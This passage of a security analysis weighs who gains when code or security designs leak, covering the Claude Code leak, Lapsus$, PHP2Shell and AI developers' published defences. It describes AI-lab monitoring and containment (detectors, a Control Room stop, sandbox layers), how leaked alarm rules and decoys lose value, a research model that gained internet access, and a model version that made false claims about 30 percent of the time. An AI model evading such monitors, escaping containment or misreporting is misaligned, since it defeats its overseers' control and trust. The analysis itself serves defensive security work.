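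These studies measure knowledge of flaws, not of designs. Two teams that examine the same gateway may find different mistakes in it, but both will see that it requires a hardware key. Services that have all obtained a design therefore probably share much more knowledge of it than these rates imply. The studies show very little about services that have not obtained it, because all the searchers studied could obtain the software. They are most useful as a warning that one skilled searcher often doesn't know what another has found.

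A low rate of rediscovery is also compatible with Shostack's point that attackers may already know enough. Ablon and Bogart note that overlap may be small because software has so many flaws that searchers seldom find the same one. In that case, a rival that does not know of a particular flaw can probably find another that works equally well.

### Rediscovery since AI began finding bugs

Both studies predate AI bug-finding, and overlap has probably risen since. Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the maker time to fix it. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, notes that this practice assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Linux kernel developers no longer assume this about bugs that AI finds. Under their new rules, people report such bugs publicly (Pogorelec, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*, 2026). According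 to Rudra's *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (2026), the rules changed because AI finds the same bugs so quickly that secrecy only delays the fix.

Few figures are available. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its cyber model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, and people were already discussing a third of them in public, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026). That share is well above the older rates, but they aren't directly comparable, because the kernel was attracting an unusual number of AI searchers and people can discuss a bug without realising that it is a security problem.

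*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) directly tested whether different models find the same bugs, giving three models three attempts at each of six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug in 5 of its 18 attempts, covering three of the six bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. Each task was built around a known bug, so a model searching freely would probably have found fewer of them. Today's models are much stronger and would probably find more.

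The newer figures, like those in the older studies, leave out discoveries that nobody reports. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, counts a flaw as previously unreported if it is absent from the public record and the test's own researchers had not already reported it. A flaw that a state had secretly known about for years would still count as previously unreported.

If rival services search the same program with similar models, they will probably find more flaws in common than BUSBY and the public did. This makes it more plausible that several of them already know of a flaw that a leak of the program's code would expose. It applies much less to a company's internal network.

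## Who gains when code or a design becomes public

Weaker attackers often learn something from a leak, and people who say that top-tier attackers learn nothing usually accept this. But weaker attackers are not necessarily the main winners. Some steal code themselves, and others make money from a leak without reading any of it. A state that never had the material also gains when it becomes public.

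### How attacks spread after disclosure

The best measurements cover attacks on particular flaws rather than attacks that use leaked code. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares two ways of announcing a vulnerability. The finder can tell everyone at once (full disclosure), or first tell the software's maker or security companies so they have time to prepare before attackers hear about it (limited disclosure).

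The two researchers analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their post for LSE Business Review. These systems record network traffic that matches the pattern of a known attack. The alerts dated from 2006 and 2007, according to a summary of the paper by Bhattacharya, and the researchers combined them with details of each flaw from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue. They used several statistical models, including a Cox model, which is a standard way to study how long something takes to happen. Here it estimated the risk that a firm would suffer its first attack through a given flaw on a given day.

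Full disclosure raised that risk, and made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. The total number of attacks stayed about the same, because they started sooner but also ended sooner. For example, a flaw might attract 1,000 attacks either way, but over three months after full disclosure and five months after limited disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers moved on earlier because full disclosure made defenders act faster too. The effect was larger when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked security staff.

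The result for the total number of attacks is less certain than the others. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, an earlier analysis by the same researchers of 960 clients of a security company, found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the number of attacks. People who find flaws also choose how to disclose them, so if they tend to publish the easily exploited ones immediately, some of the difference may come from the flaws themselves.

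Groups that attack thousands of firms dominate data of this kind, and a state that used a flaw against three firms would hardly show up. The study is therefore mainly evidence about weaker attackers, and it supports the view that they gain when flaws become public. It offers very little evidence about whether the most capable attackers already knew of the flaws.

### From disclosed flaws to leaked code

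Readers of leaked code have to find its flaws themselves, so attacks should start more slowly after a leak than after a vulnerability report, which identifies the flaw. But a leak can eventually reveal many flaws, including some that nobody would otherwise have found.

Ransbotham examined the effect of readable code more directly in a 2010 study comparing attacks on open-source and closed-source software. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* reports that the study used 400 million alerts, again from 960 firms. Attackers tried to exploit flaws in open-source software about three days sooner than flaws in closed-source software, and their attacks reached roughly 50 percent more of their potential targets.

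Dave Aitel, who had criticised Swire's paper six years earlier, disputed the study's result. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, Aitel (2010) argued that a single widely exploited flaw in the blogging software WordPress could skew it. Aitel also pointed out that Microsoft releases its fixes in batches, so attackers need to build an attack on only one flaw in each batch. Open-source projects publish fixes as they go, which makes more of their flaws worth attacking. The study also ignored zero-days. These objections make the 50 percent figure hard to trust as a measure of the effect of readable code alone.

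Open-source code also has defenders that leaked code lacks. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Institute told LinuxInsider that source code makes flaws easier to find for "the bad guys and the good guys", and that users of open-source software can fix a flaw themselves. Outsiders who find a flaw in leaked code can report it but must wait for the owner to fix it.

### The Windows leaks

Part of the source code of Windows NT and Windows 2000 appeared online in February 2004. eWeek estimated the leak at about 15 percent of the code and worried that an attack through an unknown hole could be "virtually unstoppable". Within days, someone who had read the code published a flaw in Internet Explorer 5, but Microsoft had already removed it from a newer version of the browser. Source code for Windows XP leaked in September 2020, six years after Microsoft stopped supporting XP for most customers. Microsoft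 had promised China a look at that code in 2003, so the argument that top-tier attackers already had the material fits this leak unusually well. It may also fit a smaller leak of Windows 10 code, which Microsoft confirmed in 2017 (Morris, 2017, *Windows 10 Source Code Leaked*). Slashdot's *32TB of Windows 10 Internal Builds, Core Source Code Leak Online* reports that this code came from the Shared Source Kit, a package that Microsoft already gave to selected outsiders.

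### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that lets the company's AI models read files, run commands and write programs on a developer's computer. On 31 March 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 with a file it should have left out. Anyone who opened the file could read more than 512,000 lines of source code in about 1,900 files.

Before a release, a program called a bundler combines the engineers' files and shortens many of the names in them. A line such as `if (failedLogins > 5) lockAccount()` might become `if(a>5)b()`. A source map is a debugging file that connects the shortened code to the original, and this one contained the full original text. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, Anthropic's bundler creates source maps by default, and nobody had configured the packaging system to exclude them.

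The researcher Chaofan Shou noticed the file and posted about it on X. Anthropic withdrew the version, but people had already copied the code. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that the company's takedown request briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from GitHub. Anthropic said this was more than it had intended and withdrew most of the request. By then, programmers had used AI to rewrite the tool in other programming languages.

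Anthropic told Fortune that the leak was a packaging mistake and had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leak did not expose model weights either. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025. Anyone who kept that copy had a head start on understanding the new one.

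#### What was already public

Much of Claude Code was readable before the leak. Savchenko, in *Claude Code's Source Didn't Leak. It Was Already Public for Years*, examined the 13-megabyte file that Anthropic ships to every user. The bundler had shortened the variable names but not hidden the logic or encrypted the text. In under two seconds, a script extracted almost 148,000 pieces of text, including the instructions Claude Code gives the model. Savchenko then asked Claude to explain the code, and it did. Another developer, Geoffrey Huntley, had published a readable AI-made reconstruction months earlier.

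Savchenko sells a tool that makes shipped code harder to read, and so has a reason to stress how exposed ordinary code is. But anyone can repeat the test, and Savchenko also lists what the leak added: the engineers' comments and to-do notes, the real file names, and details of unreleased features. One of those features was Kairos, a version of the agent that would run constantly in the background.

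Some of the new material would have interested an intelligence service more than a criminal. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the files referred to unreleased models and to a test result showing that version 8 of a model codenamed Capybara made false or exaggerated claims about 30 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent for an earlier version. Nobody could have learned that result by taking the shipped program apart. Roy Paz of the security company LayerX told Fortune that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help "sophisticated actors" understand how the company deploys its models and try to get round its safeguards.

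Top-tier attackers quite plausibly learned little from the leak about the parts of Claude Code that were already running on users' computers. They could have studied the shipped file, and so could weaker attackers with an AI model. To get the comments, plans and test results, a state would have needed to steal them or use an insider.

#### Which flaws the leak revealed

Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium called the leaked code "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation", though it gave meaningful insight into how the tool enforces permissions and resists abuse. VentureBeat similarly thought that its main effect was to remove the effort of research. Both descriptions suggest that researchers would find flaws faster, and several reports of flaws appeared within days.

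The security company Adversa AI found the flaw with the clearest link to the leak. Users can give Claude Code a list of commands that it must never run, and the flaw let an attacker make the program stop enforcing the list without warning the user. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) quotes a comment from the source code in which an engineer explains the design decision behind the flaw. Bundlers normally remove such comments. CSO Online's *Claude Code is still vulnerable to an attack Anthropic has already fixed* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a fix but users were still exposed. The leak therefore gave readers something like the notes on unfinished repairs that hackers took from F5.

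The role of the leak is less clear for three other flaws. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Black Eye Grows as External Commodity AI Exposes Vulns* reports that Phoenix Security confirmed them shortly after the leak. All three came from the same mistake, one of the most common in software, and according to the post's title, widely available AI exposed them. Someone might well have found them in the shipped file without the leak. NVD's *CVE-2026-35022 Detail*, the official record of one of the flaws, rates it critical but marks it as disputed.

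Some reports blamed the leak for older flaws. An article on the news site NCT presented CVE-2026-21852 as the vulnerability that Adversa had just discovered. But Apostol (2026), in *Claude Code Critical Flaws Allowed RCE and API Token Theft*, had described the flaw on 26 February, more than a month before the leak, and said that Anthropic had already fixed it. The security company Check Point had reported the flaw and two others to Anthropic over several months of 2025, according to ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers*.

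Another flaw let programs bypass the limits on which websites Claude Code could contact. Anthropic said it had found and fixed the flaw before outside researchers reported it. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* dates the public fix to 27 March, four days before the leak. The fix first appeared in Claude Code 2.1.88, the version that leaked.

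| Flaws | Timing | Did the leak reveal them? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three from Check Point | Reported in 2025, fixed by 26 February 2026 | No |
| One in the website limits | Fix published on 27 March | No, according to Anthropic |
| One from Adversa | Published within days of the leak | Very probably |
| Three from Phoenix | Confirmed shortly after the leak | Possibly |

Anthropic knew about four of these eight flaws and fixed them before the leak, and only one has a strong link to it. The researchers who published the others were trying to get them fixed. An attacker who found a flaw in the leaked code would have kept quiet about it, so the table cannot show how much attackers gained.

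#### Malware in fake copies

Criminals used the leak to spread malware, which required no knowledge of the code. Within 24 hours, they had set up GitHub pages that offered the "leaked" source code, some promising unlocked business features. The download contained Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer. Help Net Security's *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware* (2026) reports that one such page appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". The latest version of the malware had at least 533 downloads, according to *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign*.

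Trend Micro found that the criminals had probably been running the same scheme since February, using the names of more than 25 software products. They "did not need the source code itself" because the publicity was enough. Weaker attackers therefore gained from the leak, and the people they harmed were curious developers rather than Anthropic. Their gain would have been just as large if every government had already had the code. Without the leak, however, the criminals would presumably have used another popular product's name, as they had done for weeks.

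### Lapsus$ and the code that teenagers stole

In the Claude Code case, weaker attackers waited for the company to make a mistake, but Lapsus$, a group whose known members included teenagers, stole code itself. In March 2022 it published source code for Microsoft's search engine Bing and its voice assistant Cortana. The group said it had released 90 percent of Bing's source code and 45 percent of the code for Bing Maps and Cortana, according to the security company GitGuardian. Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms Lapsus$ breach, denies danger of source code leaks* reports that Microsoft confirmed the theft but denied that publication created any additional risk. Microsoft had taken the same position after the SolarWinds intrusion, when the thief was probably a state.

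Besides Microsoft, Lapsus$'s victims included Nvidia, Samsung, Okta, Uber and Rockstar Games, according to *Who is Lapsus$?* by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems. ISACA considers the group more skilled than beginners who run other people's tools, but much less sophisticated than many other well-known groups. That would put Lapsus$ at OC3 or lower on RAND's scale.

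In these thefts, a group of young criminals had the code first and gave it to everyone, including states. This reverses the usual picture, in which states have the code first and criminals get it from a leak. Russian or Chinese intelligence could download Bing's source code if they did not already have it, or compare it with an older copy, if they had one, to see what Microsoft had changed.

Some of the stolen code also contained embedded secrets. Jackson, who examined the Samsung code for GitGuardian, counted 6,695. About 90 percent were for Samsung's internal services and infrastructure, and the other 670 or so might have given access to outside services such as Amazon's cloud or GitHub. GitGuardian sells software that finds embedded secrets, so it has an interest in reporting a large number, and the count doesn't show how many still worked. Any that did would have been useful to attackers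 of every skill level, and most useful to whoever tried them first, before Samsung cancelled them.

### AI and the PHP emergency

A weaker attacker who gets readable code still has to turn it into an attack. Events in October 2026 suggest that AI has made this much faster, although they didn't involve a leak. PHP, the programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, is open source, so anyone can read its code. Two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, let attackers run their own commands on a web server.

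PHP had several worrying bugs that were more than a decade old. Researchers noticed them in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so PHP's maintainers left them alone. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to build working attacks (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security*). By then, the small team that maintains PHP had known about the problem for two years (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). OpenAI said that AI had found the issue before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

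News of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit them to 17 October, four days before PHP released its fixes. Large-scale attempts began soon after the release. Whittaker reported at the end of October that websites had largely escaped mass hacks, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the industry had overreacted.

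For more than ten years, as far as anyone knows, being able to read the code was not enough to mount an attack. In 2024, even people who had found the bugs could not turn them into attacks. Two years later, a team with better tools could, but its members were specialists, and nobody has published evidence that a beginner with the same AI could have done it. It is also unclear who was behind the attempts on 17 October. They could have been criminals who had heard about the flaws and used AI to search the code for them, or a state that had known about the flaws for years and wanted to use them while it still could.

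Old leaks may become more useful to weaker attackers as their AI models improve. A stolen design gets less accurate as its owner changes things, but a flaw in leaked code persists as long as nobody rewrites the code. Someone who downloaded the Windows 2000 code in 2004 and gave up looking for flaws could now ask an AI model to look. Few people still run Windows 2000, but some of its code may survive in later versions.

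### Public leaks compared with quiet theft

A public leak gives more attackers access to the material than a quiet theft does, but it also has some advantages for the owner, most importantly that the owner knows about it. Anthropic could start repairs within hours, whereas F5 took more than a year to discover its intruders.

A public leak also brings in outside reviewers. Because the Claude Code source was public, Adversa found a flaw in it and published the finding within days, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to release the fix quickly. If a state had instead quietly copied the source in March, its analysts could have found the same flaw and used it until Anthropic released the fix, which might have taken longer without the publicity.

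If a top-tier attacker already has the material, a public leak may leave it worse off, because it learns nothing and loses the advantage of being the only reader. A state that hopes to keep the flaws it finds secret for years, as BUSBY often did, would not want thousands of people searching the same code with AI.

When the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's hacking tools in 2017, the agency could no longer count on having the most serious flaw they exploited to itself. Microsoft had released a fix for that flaw a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Within weeks, attackers used one of the tools to spread WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers in British hospitals and elsewhere. NotPetya followed in June and caused even more damage. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. The publication therefore helped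 at least two states that, as far as anyone knows, had not previously had a working copy of the tool.

These attacks also show the main limit on the advantages of publicity, which is that a fix protects only those who install it. Zhang's *Software Vulnerability Management* summarises other researchers' findings, which suggest that quick, compulsory disclosure of every vulnerability may help attackers more than the organisations at risk, because those organisations are slow to update their software. Some owners can take the more drastic step of telling customers to disable a program until it is repaired, as Symantec could with pcAnywhere.

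Whether publicity helps the owner on balance probably depends on how quickly the owner can change what leaked. Changing a password takes minutes. A flaw in a program that updates itself may take days to fix, and one in equipment that customers update by hand can take months. Changing a security architecture can take longer still, and outsiders are less help with it because they cannot test the network a leaked plan describes without breaking in. They can criticise the plan, but few of them would find the kind of mistake that Adversa found in Claude Code.

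### The Progressive case

In 1979 the US government argued in court that an article planned by The Progressive, a political magazine, would be dangerous even though the strongest adversaries already knew what it contained. The article, by the journalist Howard Morland, explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had worked out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants.

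In March 1979 the federal judge Robert Warren blocked The Progressive magazine from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs by the end of the 1960s, and the US government was worried about the countries that didn't have one. Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a group of talented scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one faster. The government dropped the case that September, after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the magazine published the article in November.

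The government could have been wrong about the danger. India said it tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea said it tested one in 2017, but nobody has publicly shown that Morland's article helped either country. Morland's success also suggests that a determined country could have worked out the same design.

Warren's reasoning nevertheless shows who has the most to gain from a published design. The Soviet Union could learn little from the article because it already had the bomb, and an amateur could do nothing with the article's information. A country that had enough scientists and factories to use the information, but did not already have it, was likely to gain the most. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's leaked security architecture could greatly help a state-sponsored group at OC4 that had not yet got into the network, but would give a hobbyist almost nothing.

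## What outsiders can already see of an AI developer's security

How much a leaked security architecture helps an attacker depends on which part has leaked. An AI developer's staff could explain some parts at a conference without making an intruder's work much easier, and developers have already published many of these. Other parts lose most of their value as soon as they leak.

### The parts of a security architecture

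| Part | Example | Does it still work when attackers know it? | Time the owner needs to change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General principles and named controls | Two people must approve any access to the model weights | Yes | Months to years, but exposure rarely makes a change necessary |
| Layout of systems | A map of which systems connect to the one that holds the weights | Mostly, but an intruder has less to work out | Months to years |
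| Monitoring rules and decoys | The amount of outgoing data that sets off an alarm | Much less well | Hours to weeks |
| Lists of people with access | The names of the employees who can approve a download | Yes, but those people become targets | Hours for access rights, much longer for the people |
| Known gaps awaiting repair | An engineer's note about a server that lacks an update | No | Days to months |
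| Embedded secrets | A password in a script | No | Minutes to hours |

These times are rough, and they start when the owner learns of the exposure. After a quiet theft, that could be years later.

Named controls lose the least effectiveness when attackers learn about them. If staff need a hardware key to log in, an attacker who knows this still doesn't have the key. A limit on outgoing traffic is equally robust. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the network holding them can send out only one megabyte per second, copying them out would take a million seconds, or almost twelve days, whether or not the thief knew about the limit.

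An alarm is less useful once intruders know what sets it off, and a decoy is less useful once they can recognize it. A decoy might be a file that no employee has any reason to open, so anyone who opens it is probably an intruder. A leaked list of the decoys would make them worthless, but a public statement that decoys exist might even help the owner, because an intruder would then have to distrust every file. For monitoring, the damage therefore comes mostly from revealing how the controls are set up rather than that they exist.

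An intruder with a map of the network still has to get past its security controls, but can spend less time exploring, which is when defenders have the best chance of catching them. The developer can't do much about a leaked map quickly, because rearranging the systems could take a year and interrupt training.

A leaked list of staff can show an attacker whom to approach. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees and 40 of them can approve access to the weights. A foreign service that approached employees at random would reach one of the 40 about once in every 100 attempts, and any of the other 99 people might report it. With a leaked list, it could approach only those 40. The company can cancel someone's access within an hour, but it can't easily replace 40 experienced people, and those who lose access still remember what they learned there.

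Notes on security gaps do the most harm while the gaps are still being fixed, as with the notes stolen from F5 and the engineer's comment in the leaked Claude Code source. Embedded secrets are easy to cancel if the owner finds every copy.

Most of the parts that fail when exposed are also quick to change, which fits Petitcolas's advice to have few secrets and make them easy to replace. The main exceptions are gaps that take months to repair and the identities of key staff. A developer whose whole architecture leaked would presumably cancel its passwords on the first day, change its alarms and decoys over the following weeks, and live with an exposed layout for a long time.

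### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also published a report on a set of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls and described several of them. Two people had to authorise access to model weights, staff computers could run only approved programs, and the company was starting to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic said this limit was useful because the weights are so large.

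Anthropic also said the safeguards were meant to stop attackers including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic. A foreign intelligence service could therefore learn from the company that this standard was not designed to stop such an operation. That would help it decide whether to attack, but would be much less help in planning the attack.

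OpenAI has published more about how its monitoring works. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. It did not publish what the detectors look for.

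OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers models from training to public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended, restricting what they can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, it isolates models in three layers. A sandbox limits a model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and controls at the edge of the network and cloud cut the whole cluster off from the internet.

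OpenAI's central Control Room system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which occurs because the servers briefly store an earlier permission to run. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026) adds that output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room breaks down. The Chinese news story also reports that OpenAI admits several layers of isolation can't guarantee that a more capable model will stay inside them.

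These two documents are mainly about containing OpenAI's own models and preventing their misuse. A spy could still learn something from them, because a boundary that keeps a model in can also obstruct someone trying to steal it. The spy would learn the number of layers of protection and their general purpose, but not which employees can change them or how the company has configured them.

Companies sometimes publish enough to show how well a control worked in practice. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job about two and a half hours after that, 日本時事新聞 reports, which seems slower than the August policy called for. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two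 independent layers, so it had already tried to close the gap by the time people read about the failure in November.

Outsiders can also learn from what a company doesn't promise. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, a RAND researcher who led its work on protecting model weights, compared developers' published plans with RAND's five security levels. Nevo concluded that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level should stop most individual professional hackers but not organised criminals or insiders. Nevo found no commitment by OpenAI to any specific security measure for models with comparable dangers. Both companies may have had better defences than they promised, and have had time to improve them since.

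Both top-tier attackers and hobbyists already know about the controls that a company has described in public, so a leak that repeated those descriptions would give neither group an advantage. Attackers would still learn something from a leaked internal document if it showed that a published control was not yet in use, or worked differently from its description.

### The SL5 Standard

Security specialists have published a design for much stronger defences than any developer is known to have. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer might reach security level 5, RAND's highest, which is meant to resist OC5 operations. The first draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialised chips. It is meant to let AI developers reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and put the defences into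 operation within six months of deciding to.

The design centres on a network with no connection to outside networks. Within it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models, and each enclave sits in a single building. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run there. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is supposed to prevent theft of the weights "even if other security measures fail". The standard requires data sent between buildings to pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one isn't enough to expose the data.

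The standard also covers people and buildings. It sorts staff into five levels by what they can access, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at each higher level. Critical operations require two authorised people. The rooms follow US government rules for handling secret intelligence, including shielding to contain stray radio signals from equipment.

Thiergart and colleagues say they are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link can be safe from a determined state. They also explain where current AI chips fall short of their requirements. This is close to publishing a list of known gaps, but the gaps are described only in general terms. Saying that the industry lacks a sufficiently secure chip doesn't identify a weak machine at a particular company, and chip makers need that information to build a better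 one.

The draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO, and Rob Joyce, who once ran the NSA's top hacking unit, among others. They may not endorse everything in it, but they were presumably comfortable with its publication, which suggests that experienced defenders think a design of this kind can still work once it is public. The design is meant to stop intelligence services with a billion dollars to spend, so it would make little sense for it to depend on those services not reading the draft.

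The standard doesn't show how secure any company is now. SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a description of the project behind it, states that current best practice at AI developers doesn't reach level 5. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Outsiders can't find a list of which controls each developer has built. That list would probably be one of the more valuable pages in a leaked architecture for a top-tier attacker.

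### What the law lets companies leave out

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. A company can redact whatever it needs to in order to protect:

- its trade secrets
- its cybersecurity
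- public safety
- the national security of the United States

The developer can also redact text to comply with other laws. If it redacts anything, it has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, their full safety and security framework and a report on each covered model. They publish a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The summary can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective.

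Neither set of rules requires a company to publish its alarm settings, the names of staff with access, or its unrepaired gaps. Lawmakers in both places evidently thought a company could safely explain its principles but not every detail. But the public can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a good control or the lack of one. California's five-year rule at least lets someone check later.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet both sets of requirements. According to the document, the company also uses a separate Preparedness Framework, and some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The document is therefore an incomplete account of OpenAI's precautions, even before any redaction.

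Under the European rules, the AI Office also holds the full text. This makes oversight easier, but it gives thieves a second place to steal the text from. The hackers who published Symantec's old code said they had taken it from Indian military intelligence. Their claim is weak evidence, but it is reasonable to worry that a government's copy could be stolen. How much a state could learn from the AI Office's copy depends on how specific the companies' descriptions are, which outsiders don't know.

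### Who has official access

Russia could demand to inspect ArcSight because Hewlett Packard Enterprise wanted to sell it there. Russia has no such leverage over OpenAI or Anthropic, which don't offer their models in Russia or China. These companies give official access mainly to friendly governments and to evaluators they choose.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has some of the deepest access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company made this arrangement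 because it wants to be accountable but can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess the company from inside: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Their work covers OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and how well its models follow their makers' intentions. The rules provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and a responsible disclosure period around publication. These precautions make sense because detailed knowledge of monitoring is among the things an intruder would most want.

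The public may see little of what evaluators see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence. The assessment covered how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not security, and Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other AI developers. Developers can therefore keep material private because of competition, even when no one is worried about hackers.

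Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from companies that provide general-purpose models in the EU, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The law also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets. The Commission's powers concern the models and the risks they create, so an inspector wouldn't necessarily see how a company has arranged its internal network.

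Governments in the United States and Britain also test models in cooperation with developers. Testers who try to make a model misbehave learn about its safeguards but may learn nothing about who can copy its weights. None of these arrangements gives Russia or China a legitimate way to learn about an American developer's security architecture. Evidence that they know it would have to be evidence of theft, recruitment or observation.

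### Two thefts from AI developers

An insider carried out the best-documented theft from a leading AI developer. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's specialised AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer, and a network card Google had designed for its AI systems. During this period Ding was involved with two Chinese technology companies and had founded one of them. Google's investigators did not question Ding until December 2023. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

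The case shows that one employee could take a large amount of technical material and go unnoticed for many months. But the charges concerned how Google builds and runs computers for AI, not how it keeps intruders out. An economic espionage conviction requires that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. It doesn't require that a government received the files, and no public evidence shows that Chinese intelligence did.

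In the other case, The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early the previous year and taken details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board in April 2023 but made no public announcement, because the hacker had not stolen information about customers or partners. It believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

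If OpenAI was right about the hacker, a weaker attacker got research information that some states may not have had. The forum was for discussing AI technology, but people who discuss their work often mention the tools and systems they use. Nobody has published the stolen messages, so it isn't clear whether they included such details.

Neither case is evidence that a state has obtained the details of an AI developer's security architecture. The closest public case is still Operation Aurora, in which attackers stole Google's login code long before today's AI companies became targets.

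### RAND's study of research know-how

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how attackers might steal "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. They consulted 20 experts in AI research, safety, hardware and software security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. The experts judged how feasible each method of attack would be for each of RAND's five levels of attacker, and the researchers compared these judgements with the experts' views on how well defences would work.

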